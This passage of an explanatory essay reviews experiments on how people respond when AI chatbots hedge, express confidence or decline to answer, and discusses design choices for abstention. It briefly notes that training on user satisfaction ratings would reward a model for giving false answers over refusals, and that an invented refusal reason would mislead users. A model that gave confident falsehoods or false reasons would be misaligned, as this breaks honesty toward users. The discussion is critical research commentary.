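An honest admission of doubt helps the hearer by warning him that the answer may be wrong, but it immediately lowers the adviser's ratings and influence. The adviser recovers some of that loss only if people find out how accurate the advice was. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, only people who got free feedback rated accurate advisers who had sounded doubtful almost as credible as accurate confident ones (4.27 against 4.41). When a chatbot admits its limits, the company behind it will lose some users.

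### How people react when a chatbot is "not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied both the benefits and the drawbacks of hedging with a fictional medical search engine. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. One group got no AI help. The others saw an AI's answers with links to sources, and everyone could search the web. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so they are old. Kim and colleagues chose the questions so that exactly half of the AI's answers were right.

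For one group, the AI never hedged. For two other groups, it hedged a randomly chosen half of its answers, using the first person with one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal wording with the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
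| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

(The first group never saw the AI's answers but often reached the same ones.)

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often, but also made them less willing to use it, which would have hurt the company behind it. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance. People answered most accurately without the AI, as one might expect when half its answers were wrong.

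The wording may have mattered because it suggested different reasons for the doubt. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the AI had found conflicting information. A few people in the two groups suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

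Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group, however, shows a larger effect for impersonal hedges, which lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The next table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Group | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
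|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges placed at random inevitably put people off some right answers as well as some wrong ones, because they are unrelated to whether an answer is right. They did little harm here because the AI was wrong so often that more doubt usually helped. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted to each impersonal hedge in the same way, they would have lost about 10.5 correct answers in every 100 by doubting it when it was right, and gained only about 1.5 by doubting it when it was wrong.

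The experiment also offers some evidence on whether admitting doubt about some answers makes the others more believable. People agreed with 80.9% of the answers from the AI that never hedged, and with 79.5% and 84.7% of the unhedged answers from the two that sometimes did. Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison, but there is no sign of a large effect in either direction. The hedges were placed at random, so there was no reason to trust the unhedged answers more.

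### The gap between a model's confidence and its wording

Hedges can be more useful if they follow a model's own confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that confidence users pick up from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. For multiple-choice questions, they took a model's confidence to be the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

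The researchers then showed 301 people the models' answers and explanations, but not these probabilities. Each person estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. People's confidence estimates were higher for it only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information about accuracy in the models' probabilities was missing from the explanations, or people failed to notice it.

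In a second experiment, the models' explanations expressed one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and the shortest, with only the hedge and the answer, had about nine. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest. A hedge may therefore lower people's confidence less when several fluent paragraphs follow it.

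Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-placed hedges by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell when an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people could search the web, and they did so for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. The man with the tablets can't look up the answer in a form he understands, but he can act on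 a hedge by waiting for the pharmacy.

### How strongly different phrases and languages work

People treat some hedges almost as refusals to answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, though the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

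How often a model hedges, and how often its confident answers are wrong, can vary with the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1) answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and say how sure they were. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak ones, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong ones, such as "I'm 100% sure". These patterns broadly match how speakers of the two languages talk. But GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin.

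Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Each person saw hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. This makes sense if people hedge in Japanese partly out of politeness, since a polite "I think" is weak evidence of doubt. But they also relied more on strongly worded replies in Japanese, 79% of the time compared with 66% in English.

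Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of people relying on confident but wrong answers by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because they combine people's reactions to trivia with a model's errors on exam questions. Still, a company that tested its chatbot's hedges only on English speakers could badly misjudge how speakers of other languages would interpret them.

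Newer models may hedge better than those in these experiments, and people who have used chatbots for years may read hedges differently. But Warren and colleagues also found, using confidence labels in 2026, that people respond to signs of confidence.

### Whether a model's hedges have a steady meaning

A chatbot could use "perhaps" in its own way and still be easy to interpret, as long as it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain. To measure how confident a model was in a statement, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the statement. They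 then averaged this figure over all the statements in which the model had used a given phrase.

Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a phrase was a fairly good guide to the confidence behind a particular statement. For GPT-5, the two differed by about 11 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one set to a different set, the error rose to 26 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 8 to 12 points, but the ranking of its phrases by confidence changed a good deal between sets. "I think" may therefore express a different level of confidence in a statement about history than in one about drugs.

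Most models ranked their phrases in much the same order everywhere when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, but much of the agreement came from including it. When they left out unhedged statements, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can usually learn more from whether such a model hedged at all than from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

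The measure captures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. So even a chatbot whose hedges matched its confidence perfectly would give some wrong answers without hedging.

### Comparing a hedge with the system's other answers

Suppose four chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. They differ only in where they hedge.

| Chatbot | Answers with a hedge | Right, of those | Right, of the others |
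|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges every answer | 100 | 80% | – |
| Hedges at random | 25 | 80% | 80% |
| Hedges where it is likely to be wrong | 25 | 40% | 93% |
| Almost never hedges | 2 | 0% | 82% |

The first chatbot hedges every answer, so its hedges don't help users tell which answers are wrong. The second chatbot's hedges look more selective but are just as uninformative. With the third, a hedge should lower a user's confidence from 80% to 40%, and the lack of one should raise it to 93%.

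These two changes have to balance. If a chatbot hedges a share h of its answers,

overall accuracy = h × accuracy of hedged answers + (1 − h) × accuracy of unhedged answers

If an adviser's hedged answers are less accurate than its average, its unhedged answers must be more accurate than average. An adviser's doubts about some answers can therefore make the rest more credible. The gain is small if the adviser rarely hedges. For example, the fourth chatbot hedged only two answers, and both were wrong, but a user should still be only 82% confident in an unhedged answer from it.

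To judge a hedge from his chatbot, the man could look back at its answers about other medicines. If most of them began with "I'm not sure, but", another hedge should hardly change his mind, but he should take it seriously if it is the first he has seen. He should compare answers to similar questions in the same language, since a hedge can mean something different on other topics or in other languages. He also shouldn't let a long explanation reassure him.

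To find out whether a chatbot hedges where it is more likely to be wrong, a buyer has to check its answers. The buyer can test it on questions with known answers and compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express their confidence in words unless asked, so the buyer may have to instruct the chatbot to mark the answers it is unsure of.

People tend to rely on a plain answer, such as "These two drugs are safe together", even more than on one that begins with "I'm certain". But if a chatbot gives nearly all its answers without a hedge or a claim of certainty, the missing hedge is hardly any evidence that it knew the answer.

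## Predicting how people respond when an AI declines to answer

When a chatbot abstains instead of giving a hedged answer, the user must guess, ask someone else or give up. The abstention may also change what the user thinks of the chatbot's other answers. Developers need to predict these reactions, because a chatbot that abstains at the right moments does little good if its users leave for one that always answers. Three groups of researchers published experiments on such reactions in 2026.

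### Satisfaction with false answers and with refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with an AI's reply to each one. Most of the questions concerned common beliefs, such as what happens if you swallow gum or leave a phone charging past 100%. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true and a false answer to each question. One of the two appeared on screen as if the AI were typing it live.

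One group saw the AI answer all 18 questions. In the other four groups, the AI refused either two or four of the questions, saying it was unable to answer. In two of these groups it also gave a reason, either that it had not found enough relevant information or that the information it found was conflicting. A refusal with one of these reasons is an abstention, but a refusal without a reason could equally be a policy refusal. Someone who had just read the question about swallowing powdered glass might well have interpreted it that way.

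Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of each answer on the same scale.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
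| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were at least a point more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. But they still rated the false answers about 3 for accuracy, the middle of the scale, so many probably thought these answers were partly right, which would give them some reason to prefer them to no answer. The participants also never had to act on an answer, so they risked nothing by preferring a false one.

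Their general opinions of refusals were more favorable. After the 18 questions, they gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information, but only 3.0 to the statement that they would rather get some answer than none. A company that asks its customers whether they want a chatbot to admit its limits could therefore overestimate how well they will respond when it does.

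Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could have been due to chance. Nahar and colleagues think an explanation can make an occasional refusal acceptable but can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. Repetition may also have made the reasons sound formulaic, since people who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice in the same words.

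Even when the AI gave reasons for declining, two refusals lowered average satisfaction over all 18 replies from 3.38 to 3.21. The low ratings of the refusals caused nearly all of this drop, because satisfaction with the other replies hardly changed.

People's overall ratings of the AI, which covered qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, did not differ detectably between the groups. Similarly, *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) had found that people thought a system that suggested labels for data was equally competent and trustworthy whether it labelled everything or left out the uncertain cases.

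Developers often train models on people's ratings of individual replies, so the difference between the two kinds of rating matters. If they used satisfaction scores like these, they would reward a model for giving a false answer instead of refusing.

### Whether refusals made the other answers more believable

Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that an occasional "I don't know" raises or lowers belief in a chatbot's other answers. People rated true answers at 3.98 when the AI never refused to answer and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did. Judging by the reported margins of error, refusals are very unlikely to have raised these ratings by more than about a tenth of a point. People also did not think that an AI that sometimes refused was more confident in the answers it gave.

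In this experiment, the AI's caution involved no discernment. Half of its answers were false in every group, and the experimenters spread the refusals evenly over the questions, so a refusal had nothing to do with how hard a question was. The researchers nevertheless conclude that users do not automatically recognise caution as discernment.

| Refusals | True answers | False answers | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate |
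|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 50% | 64% |

Anyone who recognised the false answers would have had good reason to call this AI a bluffer, even after four refusals, so people who gave it no extra credit for refusing were right.

They could not have known this at the start, though, and nobody told them which answers were false. If most people took any admission of ignorance as a sign of care, the ratings should have reflected that at least partly. The experiment is therefore evidence that people don't automatically rate an AI higher for refusing to answer, but it cannot show whether they would give credit to an AI that had earned it.

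Several features of the experiment could also have hidden an effect:

- The replies came in random order. With two refusals among 18 replies, on average a third of the answers came before the first refusal, which could not have influenced their ratings. With four refusals, it was a fifth.
- The researchers avoided obscure topics. An AI that can't find enough information about swallowing gum looks poorly informed, and this could cancel out any credit for honesty.
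- If some people trusted the answers more after a refusal and others trusted them less, the average would not have moved.
- People could judge many of the answers from their own knowledge, so they had less need to consider what sort of source the AI was.

The man with the tablets has no such knowledge, and he heard the chatbot's admission before its answer. Nahar and colleagues' result is weak evidence that the admission would not make most people in his place believe the answer more, but nobody has tested people in quite that position.

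### Accepting later advice from an AI that sometimes abstains

People may act on advice more often without rating it as more accurate. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured how people used an AI's advice after the AI had sometimes withheld it. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding of the instructions.

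Each participant made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest retirement savings or which credit card to get. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether their choices were good, as is common with real financial decisions, whose results may take years to appear.

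Everyone got advice on the first two decisions. Over the next four, one group still got advice every time, while the other group twice saw only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, everyone got advice again, and the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so accepting its advice meant switching.

The researchers had told the second group beforehand that the AI would offer advice only when it would be highly valuable, and that its advice reflected "high-confidence, high-value input". In fact, they had picked the decisions without advice at random, and the withheld advice would have been just as good. Because the quality of the advice was the same for both groups, any difference in acceptance had to come from people's reactions.

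The table separates the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest from the other 340. All figures except those for mental burden come from the last two decisions.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted it | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts' mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
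| Others' mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Self-rated experts' confidence in the advice (0–100) | 78 | 76 |
| Others' confidence in the advice (0–100) | 69 | 65 |
| Self-rated experts' final choices that were good | 78% | 87% |
| Others' final choices that were good | 90% | 85% |

Among self-rated experts, acceptance was 15.1 percentage points higher if the AI had sometimes abstained, but with so few experts, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Among the other participants, acceptance was 5.3 points lower. In the main analysis, this fall could be due to chance, although a secondary analysis of 228 participants found a significant fall. The difference between the two groups' responses was significant, but it was no longer so when the researchers also counted people with more moderate opinions of their skills as experts.

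People's responses when the AI declined to answer seem to have depended more on how skilled they thought they were than on their actual skill, since their accuracy before seeing any advice did not predict those responses.

Abstaining seems to have helped mainly by keeping experts from becoming less willing to accept the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions on which an expert's first choice was poor. Early on, acceptance rates were similar, at 57% among experts whose AI always advised and 61% among those whose AI would later abstain. Acceptance then fell to 41% in the first group but was 67% in the second after those experts had seen the AI abstain.

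### Less mental burden or more credibility

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental burden. People who feel competent have to reconcile each piece of advice with their own opinion, and may tire of doing so. When the AI abstains, they have no advice to reconcile. Self-rated experts did report less burden if the AI had abstained, while other people reported no change.

However, the researchers estimate that this relief raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15.1-point difference remains unexplained. People also rated their burden after making all their decisions, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the AI as less demanding because they had accepted it.

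Disagreement with the AI is another possible explanation. When the AI abstained for one group, it recommended an alternative to the other group, even to people who had already chosen well. The AI therefore disagreed with people who always got advice about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once for the others, and confident people might have tired of being contradicted. Experts who had met more disagreements were no less likely to accept the later advice, but that comparison included only 55 people, too few to rule the explanation out.

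The experiment gives little support to the idea that abstaining made the AI's advice more credible. Experts were no more confident in its recommendations when it had sometimes abstained, even though the instructions had practically encouraged them to be. This is the most important part of the result for anyone deciding how far to believe an adviser, because it means people can follow a source more often without finding it more believable.

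Following the AI more often helped these experts because its advice was always sound. A company could program a chatbot that gives poor advice to abstain at random in the same way, and confident users might then follow more of its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test this.

The AI's silences also led to worse choices. During the four decisions in which it sometimes abstained, 83% of final choices were good, compared with 91% in the group that always got advice. Over the last six decisions, self-rated experts made about as many good choices as that group, because they later accepted more good advice. The others averaged about half a good choice fewer per person. A real chatbot should do better, since it would ideally withhold bad advice instead of good advice.

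### Users who stop saying "I don't know"

A chatbot that always answers can also affect whether its users admit their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also ask an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

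In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, which replaced the AI's live replies with recorded wrong ones, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results.

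| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence also rated | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

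Without payment, people who had the AI gave about a third as many right answers as those without it, so many of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100, compared with 30 without the AI, in the one experiment that measured confidence.

People were somewhat more careful when wrong answers cost them money, and requested the AI's answer less often in the two experiments where they had to ask for it. But people with the AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it. When the screen repeated the payment rule at every question, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

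Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' deference to the AI cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. Most chatbots answer most everyday questions correctly, and someone who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time has good reason to adopt its answer and stop saying "I don't know". Newer models often got all but the hardest of these questions right. The experiments show how strongly people defer to an AI before they learn how accurate it is on this kind of question, not how they would treat one they knew to be inaccurate. Giving up a right answer that one already knew is harder to excuse, though even that can be sensible for someone who only half remembers the film.

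The AI in these experiments was not designed to decline questions. If it had declined the ones it could not answer, people would probably have gone back to declining about a third of them, as they did without the AI. Nobody tested this, however, and people do not always respond to an AI that declines to answer as they would if they had no AI.

### Questions the AI leaves open

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study in which clinicians assessed cases with an AI that gave predictions for some possible conditions and withheld them for others. Withholding predictions partly protected the clinicians from the AI's mistakes. But it also led them to miss more conditions than clinicians working without AI, and so to undertreat patients.

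The clinicians may have taken the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though the researchers had made them confirm beforehand that silence meant no opinion either way. Only clinicians who had not used AI before were affected.

The same thing could happen to the man with the tablets if he asked the chatbot to list everything that interacts with his blood thinner. If the list omitted the new drug because the chatbot had no information about it, he might conclude that the drug was safe. An abstention inside a longer answer has to be visible, for example as a note that the chatbot has no information about the new drug.

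In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people judged conservation data with help from an AI that passed some cases on to them. They were significantly more accurate when told that the AI had passed on a case but not shown its prediction. Papenmeier and colleagues also found a risk in showing doubtful suggestions, since labels on ambiguous items could sway people without their noticing, even towards wrong answers.

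These results suggest that a chatbot that declines to answer should do so plainly, without adding its best guess. Kim and colleagues' experiment with hedged medical answers is a partial counterexample, because people who could search the web coped fairly well with a doubtful answer. A guess may be useful to someone who will check it. The man can't check, and if the chatbot wrote "I don't know, but probably safe", he might remember mainly "probably safe".

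### Choosing how a chatbot abstains

A developer has to decide how often a chatbot should abstain, whether it should give a reason, what to tell users in advance, and whether to treat all users alike. The experiments provide evidence on each decision but don't settle any of them.

How often a chatbot should abstain depends mainly on how often it would be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Users' reactions are a poor reason to change that rate. People dislike each refusal, but Nahar and colleagues found no detectable damage to the AI's overall reputation when it refused up to 22% of questions. Higher rates are untested. Gemini 4 Argon leaves about half of the questions in AA-Omniscience unanswered, and a user with questions that hard might lose patience. Adding abstentions just to keep experts receptive would be a mistake, since the random silences in Wolczynski and colleagues'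 study deprived people of good advice.

Giving a reason makes a rare refusal more acceptable, and a true reason can also show the user whether the chatbot lacks knowledge or is following a rule. Nahar and colleagues assigned their two reasons to questions without regard to what any model had found, and the reasons still made people more satisfied with rare refusals. A company could therefore please its users with an invented reason, which would mislead them about what the chatbot knows.

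An AI's reasons for declining to answer are probably most useful when they point to a next step. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports do not support an answer, it replies "I don't know", briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months. In interviews, users said these replies showed them what the assistant covered and were a sign that they could trust it.

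This is more favourable than Nahar and colleagues' result, perhaps because users can understand that a library of development reports lacks a certain fact, whereas a general chatbot has no obvious limits. The assistant also links its answers to exact pages, which gave users a better reason to trust it than its admissions of ignorance did. The study was not designed to separate the effects of these two features, and most of its authors work for the World Bank.

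No experiment here isolates the effect of announcing a policy. Wolczynski and colleagues announced one and Nahar and colleagues did not, but their studies also differed in almost every other way. The announcement alone seems to have had little effect, since experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates until the AI first abstained. The clinicians' mistakes also show that people can understand a policy and still misinterpret the AI's abstentions.

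A company that tells users its chatbot answers only when confident should be able to support this with figures. For example, it could say that the chatbot declines 30% of questions about medicines and answers 95% of the rest correctly. Users would then have the two numbers they need, coverage (here 70%) and selective accuracy. These experiments do not show whether people would understand those numbers or adjust their trust.

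Researchers disagree about whether an AI should abstain less with some users. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest giving confident, experienced people an AI that abstains, and people who depend on guidance one that advises consistently. Nahar and colleagues also found differences between users. They measured how strongly each person wanted definite answers, using statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People with a strong wish for certainty rated the AI that never refused at 3.64 overall and the ones that sometimes refused at about 3.23. But these people were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, and Nahar and colleagues warn against lowering the standard for answering to please them.

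Nahar and colleagues have the better argument where a wrong answer could do harm. Wolczynski and colleagues' AI always had good advice to give, so declining to answer could only hurt people who needed guidance. A real chatbot that always answered inexperienced users would have to guess whenever it didn't know, and they are the least likely to notice a bad guess. It would be safer to use the same standard for abstaining with everyone and give inexperienced users more help afterwards, such as the name of someone to ask.

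The main thing left to test is whether people notice when an AI abstains at the right moments. Suppose three chatbots face the same 24 questions, and each would get 16 right if it answered them all.

| Chatbot | Declines | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Abstains at random | 6 | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Abstains where it would be wrong | 6 | 16 | 2 | 89% |

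Researchers could assign each participant to one of these chatbots for the 24 questions and tell half of the participants the right answer after each question. They could then ask everyone how much they believe the chatbot's answers to further questions that they can't check. If people can recognise well-placed abstentions, participants who were told the right answers should believe the third chatbot more than the other two. If people simply like modesty, these participants should believe both chatbots that abstain more than the one that always answers. Participants who weren't told the answers would show whether people can recognise well-placed abstentions when, like the man with the tablets, they never find out which answers were right.
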